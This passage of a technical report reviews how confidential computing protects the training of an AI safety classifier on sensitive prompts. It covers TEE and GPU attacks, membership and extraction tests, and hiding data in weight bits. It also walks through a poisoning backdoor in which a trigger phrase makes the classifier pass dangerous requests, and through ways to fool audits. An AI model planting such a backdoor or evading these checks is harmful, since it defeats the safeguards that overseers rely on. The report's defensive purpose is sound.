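A seventh condition, requiring the machine to be on the list of permitted machines mentioned earlier, would stop this insider. Intel's certificate ties each Provisioning Certification Key to the chip it came from, so a key from the insider's server can't produce a valid report for a listed machine. The check fails only if the attacker extracts a key from a listed machine.

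Sakurai's TEE Anchor turns such a list into certificates. An organisation signs one for each of its chips, and a verifier compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation report. This added about 5 milliseconds to verification on Intel machines. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate immediately, without waiting for the chip maker. Sakurai works for Acompany, which has a commercial interest in confidential computing. A developer with a dozen servers could manage with an ordinary list, as long as two people must approve each addition.

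### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two other attacks became public a few weeks before TEE.fail, but both targeted the older DDR4 memory. One of them, WireTap, was by many of the same researchers as TEE.fail and also observed memory traffic to break the confidentiality of SGX on servers.

Battering RAM defeats integrity as well as confidentiality. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory, so an attacker can access protected data through an address that the processor doesn't protect. An earlier attack, BadRAM, created such duplicates by making a memory module report twice its real size. AMD responded by adding a startup check for duplicate addresses. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that Battering RAM avoids this check by creating the duplicates after the check has run.

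AMD doesn't plan to fix the attack described in its notice *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which appears to cover Battering RAM. AMD says the attack is outside the published threat model, the list of attacks that SEV-SNP is meant to resist. The published forms of WireTap and Battering RAM don't work on servers with DDR5 memory, but TEE.fail does. Servers for NVIDIA's B200 normally use DDR5.

### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

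AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD is not fixing TEE.fail because it considers physical attacks out of scope, as Intel does. The press article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* complains of "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" from companies that use TEEs, as customers may not realise how much the technology doesn't protect against.

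Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the design assumes the hypervisor's operator is hostile, but also that whoever houses the running machine won't attack it physically. In the cloud, the operator and the host are usually the same company. Asad and colleagues, who work for a confidential computing company, argue that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks. The attacks do confirm that the hardware can't stop them, but customers still need some other protection.

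AMD sometimes releases fixes for physical attacks that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) covers one such attack, which could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD released firmware updates for its EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 processors, but the 7003 update didn't change the boot loader's version number. A key service that checks only that number may be unable to tell whether a machine has the fix, so it should also check the separate status bit that AMD lists.

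In a developer's own guarded data centre, the makers' position is mostly reasonable. The TEE protects the run from remote administrators, and the locked room protects the hardware. Some of the systems that TEE.fail broke were blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own machine, whereas a developer can refuse every machine it doesn't own. However, a retired server still contains a valid key. The developer should remove the server's chip from its list of accepted chips before the server leaves the building, or a later owner could extract the key and use it.

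A developer that rents machines in a data centre uses a TEE because it doesn't fully trust the provider, but it still has to rely on the provider's guards for physical security. It can check who manages the machine. AMD lets cloud providers sign attestation reports with a key that identifies the provider, and Intel has a system in which a machine's owner signs a certificate for it. Both make it harder to pass off a server in someone's garage as one in a guarded data centre, but neither shows whether the provider's technicians can be trusted. The TEE still protects against the provider's remote administrators, but the developer depends on contracts and audits for protection against the technicians.

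The makers' position gives the developer no protection against **an insider with physical access to the machines**. Someone who administers the host and can also open the server has both kinds of access that TEE.fail requires, and could easily afford the equipment. The best precaution is to avoid giving one person both. A technician without administrator privileges, or an administrator who can't enter the room, would then need an accomplice or stolen credentials. Cameras, tamper-evident seals and requiring two people for every visit also help. A small team may find it difficult to divide access this way, because the same person often maintains the software and replaces broken parts.

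### Flaws that a remote administrator could use

A locked room doesn't stop software attacks. These are more embarrassing for the hardware's makers than physical attacks, because the makers promise to protect against a hostile host.

| Flaw | What failed | What a host administrator could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntrySign (AMD, 2025) | The check on microcode updates | Load unauthorised microcode, then read or alter a guest's data | Microcode and firmware updates |
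| RMPocalypse (AMD, 2025) | Protection of the Reverse Map Table at startup | Alter the table and corrupt a guest's memory | Firmware updates |
| StackWarp (AMD, 2026) | Separation of two threads on one processor core | Corrupt a guest's data or change which instructions it runs | Updates released |
| Live migration flaw (Intel, 2026) | The ban on debugging a protected guest | Take complete control of the guest | Updated TDX module |
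| Fabricked (AMD, 2026) | Protection of the chip's internal data routing | Read a guest's memory and forge reports | Firmware updates |

EntrySign was a flaw in how AMD processors verify updates to microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. The processor should accept only updates AMD has signed, but its signature check used an insecure hash. AMD first listed processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, then added Zen 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*. AMD's updates fix the check, and AMD says a guest can confirm through attestation that a machine has the fix.

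*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities, the worst of which could make a guest debuggable while it was moving between machines. A training guest could therefore have attested with debugging off, passed the release rule's check, received the data key and become readable afterwards. The other four could leak the TDX module's confidential memory. A training run doesn't need to move between machines while running, so the developer can launch the guest without migration support.

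Intel supplied corrected software between September and December 2025, but planned to start the process that lets verifiers check for the update only after the flaws became public in February 2026. For some months, verifiers may therefore have been unable to tell a corrected machine from a vulnerable one.

Accounts of Fabricked differ on its severity. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* mentions only possible damage to a guest's integrity and gives the flaw a medium score of 5.9 out of 10. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the flaw also let a hostile host read a guest's memory and forge attestation reports. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, told AMD in August 2025, and the details became public in April 2026. It is safer to plan for the more serious account, since the fix is the same either way.

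AMD likewise treats StackWarp as a minor problem. Its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates its severity at 3.2 out of 10 on one scale and 4.6 on another. Shen and Qin say StackWarp can redirect what a guest program does, which for a training program could mean skipping a check or writing data to the wrong place.

New flaws continue to appear. In a February bulletin, AMD (2026) described a weakness in an on-chip debugging interface, with a score of 8.7, that could expose or alter data. AMD has also provided updates for the flaws in that bulletin. A developer therefore has to raise the release rule's minimum firmware version with every relevant update, and may have to stop training on a machine until its manufacturer supplies the new version.

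Up-to-date firmware doesn't help if the launch measurement leaves something out. Shen and Qin describe research by Takekoshi and colleagues on ACPI tables, which the host supplies to describe a guest's hardware. These tables can contain code, and the measurement didn't cover them. A hostile host could therefore run its own code in the guest's kernel even though the measurement matched the approved value. One defence is to divide the guest into privilege levels, with a small trusted program protecting the rest from the host.

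### A root key taken from older AMD servers

The most serious software attack of 2026 affects AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Each chip contains a secret root seed from which it derives the key that signs its attestation reports. The chip hashes the seed repeatedly:

sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

Here sᵥ is the seed for firmware version v, and H is a hash function. Firmware can compute the seeds of older versions but can't invert H to get newer ones. Someone who breaks into old firmware therefore shouldn't be able to forge a report from the current version.

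Shen and Qin defeated this protection by obtaining the root seed, from which they could compute the seed for every version. They first ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw in the chip's permanent boot code, then used a second flaw to recover the seed. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which an administrator can do remotely through the server's management controller. The attacker can then produce validly signed reports that list any firmware version.

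AMD and the researchers disagree about whether this needs a fix. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage "a legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021" and says it doesn't work on modern firmware. According to Shen and Qin, AMD told them that the second stage needed no action because it depends on the first. But an administrator who controls the firmware can reinstall the old version, and the code built into the chip doesn't prevent this. AMD's answer is unconvincing because the hash chain exists to protect against that situation.

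A list of permitted chips doesn't help, because the administrator can take the seed from a listed machine. The developer should exclude EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors from confidential training. Shen and Qin tested only Milan and don't claim that the attack works on later generations.

### Side channels

A side channel reveals secrets through something other than the data itself, such as timing, power use or the pattern of memory accesses. Deterministic encryption creates a side channel when the host can read a guest's ciphertext, as it can on older AMD servers. An attacker can use this side channel without physical access.

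Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights this way. The blog doesn't describe the model or specify how much of it the attackers recovered. Shen and Qin also cite research that used ciphertext to steal the input data of neural networks running in TEEs. These attacks exploit the CPU's memory, so they pose the greatest risk to models that run on the CPU. In the hypothetical run, the GPU does the training in its own memory, but the prompts and any checkpoints still pass through the guest's memory.

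AMD's newer processors offer ciphertext hiding, which prevents the host from reading a guest's ciphertext. Asad and colleagues say that a guest can require this feature, so the developer should make the release rule require it on AMD machines. Ciphertext hiding doesn't stop an interposer, as TEE.fail showed on a Zen 5 server.

Other side channels remain even when the host can't see the ciphertext. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a tool that lets the host track which parts of memory an Intel TDX guest uses, down to a single cache line (normally 64 bytes). AMD's *SNPeek* describes a similar toolkit for SEV-SNP, and AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* describes attacks through the features that divide cache and memory bandwidth among programs. AMD considers all of these outside SEV-SNP's threat model and recommends constant-time code.

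That advice works for encryption software but is hard to apply to a training program. Before training, for example, a program called a tokeniser converts each prompt to numbers by looking up pieces of text in a table. The parts of the table it reads depend on the prompt's words, so a host that can track memory accesses might learn something about the prompt. None of these notices reports such an attack on training data. The developer could reduce the risk by converting each prompt only once and reusing the result in every pass. It could also reserve the whole server for the training guest, which would keep other guests off the processor but wouldn't stop a hostile hypervisor.

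### What the NVIDIA security study found

Gu and colleagues examined six routes that data and commands take between a guest and an H100. They didn't extract any training data or weights, but on some routes they found control information that the host could read or change, in addition to the readable command headers and queue positions described earlier.

One weakness affects how the GPU erases memory. The driver sends signed commands to SEC2, one of the GPU's security processors, to overwrite freed memory with zeros. The host can read these commands but can't alter them without invalidating the signature. However, SEC2 can't encrypt its replies, so the signal that it has finished is unprotected. A hostile host might be able to fake this signal and make the driver reuse memory that still contains old data. This matters less when one guest keeps the GPU for the whole run, because any leftover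 data belongs to that guest, and a separate reset also wipes the memory before the next user.

Another weakness is in the channel that sets up memory management. Some of its queue information is stored unencrypted and unsigned in shared memory, so an attacker could try to direct SEC2 to a different set of commands. The commands themselves are signed, which should stop SEC2 from running any the attacker wrote. Gu and colleagues therefore describe the damage to integrity as partial.

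The study doesn't cover Blackwell, the links between GPUs or the closed CUDA route that carries most of the data and weights. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed control information and making transfer times less revealing. NVIDIA has since introduced separate keys for the erasing commands. One of these keys was still unused when the researchers checked, and they suggest NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the commands.

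### What remains unfixed in October 2026

The main unfixed problems are:

- **Deterministic memory encryption.** Chuang and colleagues say that it affects nearly all server TEEs on commercially available hardware. Intel can't correct it through microcode, and AMD doesn't plan a fix for TEE.fail.
- **Duplicate memory addresses on DDR4 servers.** AMD's startup check doesn't stop Battering RAM.
- **The exposed root seed on EPYC Milan.** AMD has said that no further action is necessary.
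- **Memory-access side channels.** AMD's newer features reduce some of them, but a hostile host can still use others.
- **Unprotected control information in NVIDIA's confidential mode.** There appears to be no public confirmation that NVIDIA has fixed all the weaknesses that Gu and colleagues reported.

AMD and Intel have released or scheduled fixes for the other software flaws described here, but many servers get AMD's updates through their manufacturers, which can take longer. A developer that rents its machines also has to wait for the provider to install the fixes. Until a machine is patched, the key service should withhold keys from it, even if that delays retraining a classifier.

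## What can leak or go wrong when the hardware holds

Even if every machine has the latest fixes, nobody has tampered with a server, and the chips protect the training run as their makers promise, the approved program still reads every prompt, and the classifier that leaves the training guest carries traces of those prompts. The hardware also can't check whether the prompts and labels were any good.

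### Testing whether a text was in the training set

An attacker can use a membership test to try to work out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the text, but the answer can still be valuable. Someone with a new jailbreak could find out whether the developer knows about it, and someone with a copy of a colleague's chat could find out that a classifier was trained on it as an example of a user in distress.

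These tests work because a model is often more confident about examples it has trained on than about new ones. The difference is greatest when the model has overfitted, meaning it has learned its particular examples instead of general patterns. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that small medical data sets make models more vulnerable for this reason. The hypothetical classifier has 8 billion weights and only 50,000 training prompts, so it could easily overfit too.

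Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, tested classifiers that they had built from Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion weights. They trained them on public collections of toxic prompts, jailbreaks and emotional support conversations. Their attacker sends a text to the classifier, sees the probability of each label, and compares it with the output of a reference classifier trained on similar data:

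s = ln p_target(y | x) − ln p_reference(y | x)

Here x is the text and y is its correct label. If the target assigns the correct label a probability of 90 per cent and the reference assigns it 30 per cent, the score is 1.10. The text is evidently hard to classify, so the target may have been trained on this example. If the probabilities are 99 and 98 per cent, the score is only 0.01 and the attacker learns almost nothing.

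Hard texts are therefore the most revealing, and Hughes and colleagues used another classifier to pick them out. They attacked a classifier that detects users who may need emotional support, and identified 19 per cent of the training conversations that indicated distress, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. This was 3.5 times as many as a standard attack found, so the standard attack hardly beat guessing, which would identify 5 per cent. The new attack scores only the hard texts it selects, so the 19 per cent probably doesn't apply to the whole training set.

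The attacker's certainty also depends on what share of the candidates were in the training set. If 500 of 1,000 candidates were, the attack would correctly flag 95 of them and wrongly flag 25 others. If only 50 were, it would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 48.

Standard attacks could hardly identify unsafe training examples in classifiers trained with LoRA, but selecting hard texts made the attacks somewhat more effective. Copying training examples to make up for a shortage also made them easier to identify. Hughes and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random training example higher than a random outside one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The average AUC on hard texts rose by 0.11 with two copies and 0.14 with four. Paraphrasing the examples instead lowered it by 0.08 to 0.10, and still made the classifier more accurate than it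 was without the extra examples. A developer with few prompts about a rare weapon should therefore paraphrase them, using a model that runs inside the TEE.

The live service can also reveal less. Returning only a verdict, without probabilities, would block this attack, although other membership tests need only labels. Hughes and colleagues tried adding random noise to the classifier's raw scores. Small amounts lowered the attack's AUC by 2 to 5 percentage points and the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. An attacker who can repeat a question many times could average the noise away, so the service should give the same noisy answer each time for the same text.

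### Getting the text back out

Extraction goes further than a membership test because it recovers text the attacker didn't already have. A service that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" can't output a training prompt. However, a classifier built from a language model may still be able to generate text, and anyone who holds its weights can try to make it reproduce the prompts. The risk is probably lower if training rewards only the correct verdict, because the model then isn't trained directly to reproduce them.

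Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often a secret has to appear in the training data before an attacker can extract it. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small language models, and repeated each one between 1 and 50 times. The attacker then gave the model the text that came just before a secret and asked for the rest. The table shows the lowest number of repetitions at which the attack recovered at least half of the secrets:

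| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma-1B | Never | Never | Never |

A later part of this section covers the protections in the last two columns. Unlike the other models, VaultGemma had already been trained with differential privacy before this experiment.

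These results probably overstate the danger for a safety classifier, since Noor and colleagues trained their models to output personal information. But all four models used LoRA, so the results do show that LoRA alone isn't enough to prevent extraction. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) had found LoRA highly resistant to extraction, and heavy repetition in the training data may explain some of the difference. Removing duplicates, which the hypothetical run already does to keep its test scores accurate, is therefore also an easy way to protect against extraction.

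A developer can run such attacks on its own classifier inside the TEE, but has to interpret the results carefully. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a chatbot will repeat almost any text when asked, whether or not the text was in its training data. The paper recommends running the same test on comparable texts that the model was not trained on. If the classifier completes 3 per cent of both its training prompts and the held-out prompts, it is probably predicting the text from context.

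### Training code that smuggles data out

A dishonest engineer can put far more data into a model than it would memorise by accident. The hypothetical training set is 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits, and the classifier has 8 billion weights. The engineer could hide the entire set by overwriting the last bit of one weight in ten. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, this changes each overwritten weight by less than 1 per cent, so the classifier would probably work as well as before. A LoRA adapter has less room, but the last bits of its 21 million numbers could still hold about 1,300 prompts.

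The restricted log can leak much less. Its five numbers every 100 steps come to about 1,800 bytes over the whole run, roughly the length of one prompt. Rounding each number to four digits would leave room for a few sentences at most. The program could also signal to a host administrator by pausing briefly on some steps, which at one bit per step could send nearly 600 bytes over the run.

Code reviewers can miss such tricks. *DLBOX*, a paper by Hur, Kim and colleagues from a 2025 security conference, describes a system that restricts what the training code can do. The system is meant for cases like a hospital renting its data to a start-up whose code it doesn't trust. Within one organisation, the people responsible for the prompts would be in the hospital's position and the training engineers in the start-up's.

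DLBOX runs the engineers' code in one process and keeps the data in another, inside a confidential virtual machine. The code never receives an actual example. It holds references to the examples and asks trusted software, such as PyTorch, to carry out operations on them. DLBOX records every operation and releases the finished model only if the run followed these rules:

- Every example went through the same preparation, such as cropping or rescaling.
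- Every gradient came from the same error formula, applied to each example in the same way.
- The weights changed only through gradients that together covered all the examples.

The reasoning is that honest training learns patterns common to many examples, so it does not require singling any out. Copying a prompt into the weights breaks the rules because it changes the weights without using a gradient.

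Hur and colleagues measured how many images an attacker could recover from one trained model under increasingly strict controls:

| Control | Best remaining attack | Photos recovered, of 60,000 | Chest X-rays recovered, of 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Copy the files | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| Only a model file may leave | Write the data into the weights | 17,060 | 1,853 |
| The model must also be accurate | Train the weights to resemble the data | 2,470 | 53 |
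| The code must also not memorise deliberately | Reconstruct images from gradients | About 3 | 1 |
| DLBOX | Reconstruct images from the finished model | About 0 | About 0 |

The third row looks optimistic because it relies on an accuracy test to stop anyone from writing data into the weights, and the last-bit trick would probably pass such a test. DLBOX should stop the trick if its own software has no flaws.

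Training took 4 per cent longer on average for the image models, and 38 per cent longer in the worst case, a very small model. The average for language models was about 2 per cent. The tests used an ordinary GPU that Hur and colleagues assumed to be trustworthy, so these figures exclude any overhead from GPU confidential mode.

DLBOX also has a gap that matters for safety data. An engineer who knows how a secret jailbreak begins could write a preparation step that blanks out every prompt without that opening. DLBOX's rules allow this because the step treats all prompts alike, but the model then learns only from the jailbreak. Hur and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and expect it to affect only examples that the attacker partly knows. An accuracy test would expose a crude version of the attack, since the classifier would be useless.

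The rules can also block legitimate work. Developers often train a model on rare examples more than once, which breaks the third rule unless the system makes an exception for whole categories. Engineers also sometimes need to look at real data. Hur and colleagues suggest letting the data's owner set an allowance of tens to about a hundred examples, and treating those as leaked. For the hypothetical run, a hundred prompts would be 0.2 per cent of the training set.

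### Differential privacy

None of these measures limits what an honestly trained model reveals about its data. Differential privacy does, by making sure that the model would have turned out much the same without any one record. A training method M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The other number, δ, is a small allowance for cases that exceed the main limit, and is often about one in 100,000.

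The formula also limits every membership test, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If a test wrongly accuses 5 per cent of outside texts, it can correctly identify at most this share of the training texts:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 14% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 37% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% |

A developer would need an ε of about 1.3 to guarantee that no attack beats the 19 per cent that Hughes and colleagues achieved. An ε of 5 provides almost no formal guarantee. Noor and colleagues extracted nothing at that setting, but their attacks may have been weaker than the worst case that the formula allows for.

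The usual training method, DP-SGD, changes how the program handles gradients. It computes a separate gradient g for each example and clips it to a maximum length C:

ḡ = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. If C is 1, the program multiplies a gradient of length 5 by 0.2 and leaves one of length 0.6 unchanged, so a strange prompt can't change the weights much more than an ordinary one. The program then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size. The noise hides whatever influence each prompt still has. It is essential because clipping without noise only delayed extraction in the experiment by Noor and colleagues.

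Holding 32 separate gradients in memory at once would take 512 gigabytes for full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-weight classifier, but only 1.3 gigabytes with LoRA. This makes LoRA more practical for private training.

The main drawback of differential privacy is lower accuracy. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports one test in which an image classifier's accuracy fell from 92 per cent with ordinary training to 72 per cent at an ε of 8 and 53 per cent at an ε of 2. Fine-tuning a language model usually loses less accuracy, because the model has already been trained on the language. Accuracy would probably fall most for the rarest categories of harm, since noise that hides one prompt can also hide a pattern that appears in only five.

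Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record, so it is weaker for content that appears in several. If the same jailbreak appears in 10 records, the ε for that jailbreak is up to 10 times as large. Differential privacy also doesn't hide what thousands of prompts have in common. A classifier has to learn where the developer draws the line between safe and unsafe, and anyone who can query it enough times will learn roughly where that line is.

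### Certifying private training on an ordinary GPU

Noise makes a model worse, so a developer that has promised differential privacy has a reason to leave it out. On a confidential GPU, attestation can show that the approved program, with its noise, was the one that ran. Ge and colleagues designed a system for older GPUs that have no confidential mode. A TEE on the CPU supervises while the untrusted GPU does most of the work:

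1. The GPU computes, clips and averages the gradients for a batch, then sends the result to the TEE.
2. The TEE makes a secret random choice, which selects one step in ten for checking.
3. The TEE generates the noise, updates its own copy of the model, and sends the GPU the random seed it used so that the GPU can make the same update.
4. Other processes in the TEE recompute the selected steps while training continues. The TEE certifies the model only if all the checks pass.

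The GPU has to commit to a gradient before it can access the noise and before the TEE can decide whether to check that step, so the GPU cannot adapt its answer to either.

Even a GPU that works correctly gives slightly different results from a CPU, because the two round numbers differently. An attacker who controls the GPU could hide small changes within that margin on every step. The TEE therefore adds up the differences it finds and ends the run if the total passes a limit. It also repeats checks with doubtful results using more precise arithmetic.

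If the TEE checks each step with probability p, its chance of catching a GPU that fakes M steps is

1 − (1 − p)^M

With p at 10 per cent, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of detecting the faking if 50 steps are faked, but only a 10 per cent chance if one is. Ge and colleagues argue that a few faked steps do little harm. When they tried to make a model more accurate by faking up to 60 steps, it hardly improved, and they found no measurable extra leakage in membership tests.

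However, that argument assumes a company that wants a better model, and an insider may want one particular record. Ge and colleagues also work out the worst case, in which M faked steps out of T, on a data set of N records, multiply ε by about

√(1 + (M / T) × (4N² − 1))

In the hypothetical run of 50,000 prompts and 4,689 steps, one faked step could multiply ε by nearly 1,500. Perhaps no real attack would come close to this, but the certificate doesn't rule it out.

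The checks made private training of several language models take 4.4 to 14.9 per cent longer. Running everything in the CPU's TEE would have taken 8 to 9 times as long. All the models were far smaller than the 8-billion-weight classifier, and the larger ones needed slower checks, so the overhead could be higher for the classifier.

The system doesn't keep the training data secret from whoever runs the GPU. The examples and weights are unencrypted on the GPU, which also receives the seeds used to generate the noise, and these would let its operator subtract the noise. The system is useful for convincing a regulator that a company trained its model with differential privacy. A developer that wants to hide prompts from its own administrators should run DP-SGD on a confidential GPU and keep the seeds inside the TEE.

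### Approved code and bad data

Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether its data was sound. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives the example of a program that looks up the weather. A TEE can prove that a report of rain in New York came from the right website, but not that it is raining there. In the hypothetical run, the signatures on the data set prove that named people accepted the labels, but the labels may still be wrong, or the policy behind them may be bad.

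Poisoning means planting training examples that teach a model something harmful. Suppose an insider adds 200 requests for dangerous instructions, puts the phrase "for the autumn review" in each, and labels them safe. The collection program encrypts them with the rest of the data, the people responsible for labels sign the set, and the approved code trains on it, so every security check passes. The classifier may then let through any request that contains the phrase, while its error rates look normal because no test prompt includes the phrase.

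An outsider can do something similar without changing any labels. If the developer trains on conversations that an earlier classifier flagged, an attacker could send thousands of dangerous requests that all mention a particular charity. The "unsafe" labels would be correct, but the new classifier might start blocking harmless questions about the charity.

DLBOX wouldn't stop either attack, because it processes the planted prompts like any others. Differential privacy limits the influence of each prompt, but 200 prompts that push the model in the same direction can still have an effect.

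A better defence is to record who contributed each prompt and split the data by contributor. The earlier method for finding wrong labels splits the data into five random parts, so each trial model is still trained on some of the planted prompts and learns to classify prompts containing the phrase as safe. If the developer splits the data by contributor instead, the model that scores the insider's prompts has not been trained on any of them. It should classify them as unsafe, and the mismatch with their labels would flag them for review. With ten contributors, this would take ten trial runs of at most 80 minutes each. The defence fails if the insider can spread the prompts across several contributors' files.

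### Auditing data that few people can read

Sealing the data makes all of these problems harder to notice. Engineers on an ordinary project find mistakes by accident while looking for something else, but when the data is sealed, only the annotators and a few reviewers see any prompts, and each sees a small part. The same secrecy could hide misconduct by the developer. If managers decided to have the classifier flag complaints about the company, fewer employees would be able to object.

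The most sensitive prompts may also be the ones that most need discussion. Hughes and colleagues found the strongest membership signal among texts that are hard for classifiers, and in subjective categories such as "controversial topics". People also tend to disagree about how to label such texts, so a developer would normally want more people to read them.

Attested evaluations can replace some of the lost oversight. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which an auditor and a model's owner each send encrypted files to a TEE. The auditor provides test questions and a program to score the answers, and the owner provides the weights. Neither sees the other's files, so the owner can't train the model to pass the test. The TEE runs the test and publishes a single result, with a signed report that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the program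 and the questions.

The paper's prototype ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on CPUs in Amazon's cloud, and it was slow and expensive. According to the paper's price table, running the model on a CPU inside a TEE cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The introduction's figure of 21.7 times is for a CPU outside a TEE. The prototype also had to compress the model, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 59 per cent to 51. For a model of this size, a confidential GPU would avoid the compression and most of the extra cost.

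For a safety classifier, an auditor could use the same approach to answer several questions:

| Question | Test inside the TEE | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier catch dangerous requests? | Run the auditor's secret prompts and release the error rates | Methods of attack that the auditor didn't think of |
| Are the labels right? | Let outside experts relabel a random sample on screen | A small number of planted prompts |
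| Does the data cover subjects it shouldn't? | Count the prompts on a subject, such as complaints about the company | Subjects that the counting program doesn't recognise |
| Does the classifier reveal its training data? | Run membership and extraction tests on training prompts and unseen ones | Stronger attacks |
| Did training include the promised noise? | Compare the measurement with the reviewed code | Mistakes in that code |

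The relabelling test gives a good idea of overall data quality, but a random sample of 500 would have about a 13 per cent chance of missing all 200 planted prompts.

Each answer also reveals a little about the data. Suppose an auditor counts the prompts about a toxin, then counts only those that don't contain a certain phrase. If the counts differ, the auditor learns that the phrase occurs in those prompts. The developer has to limit the number of questions or add noise to the answers. The developer and auditor should agree on these limits before training, because a developer that can refuse any question could refuse those with embarrassing answers.

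### Serving the classifier outside a TEE

If the developer runs the finished classifier on ordinary servers, administrators who copy its weights can run membership tests with exact probabilities and no limit on the number of attempts. Adding noise to the live service's answers doesn't prevent this, because the administrators can run their copy without the noise.

Someone who obtains a copy of the model can also train it further. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains that fine-tuning a model on new data can bring out text it memorised earlier. In one experiment, fine-tuning made ChatGPT reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles. Nobody appears to have tried this on a safety classifier, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model which outputs only verdicts will still do so after someone else fine-tunes it.

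Differential privacy still protects the training data in this case, because its guarantee covers the weights and anything anyone does with them. A developer that plans to serve its classifier on ordinary machines therefore has a stronger reason to use DP-SGD, or to leave the most sensitive prompts out of training. It has to decide before training, because it can't add the protection to a finished model.

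Serving the model on an ordinary server also leaves no proof that the model in use is the one that was audited. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the serving TEE hashes the weights as it loads them and refuses to run if they don't match the audited model. An ordinary server can perform the same check, but its administrator can change the program that does it. An auditor could occasionally send secret test prompts to the live service and compare its verdicts with those of the audited classifier. This would probably reveal a completely different model, but not one that an administrator had altered to let through a single phrase.
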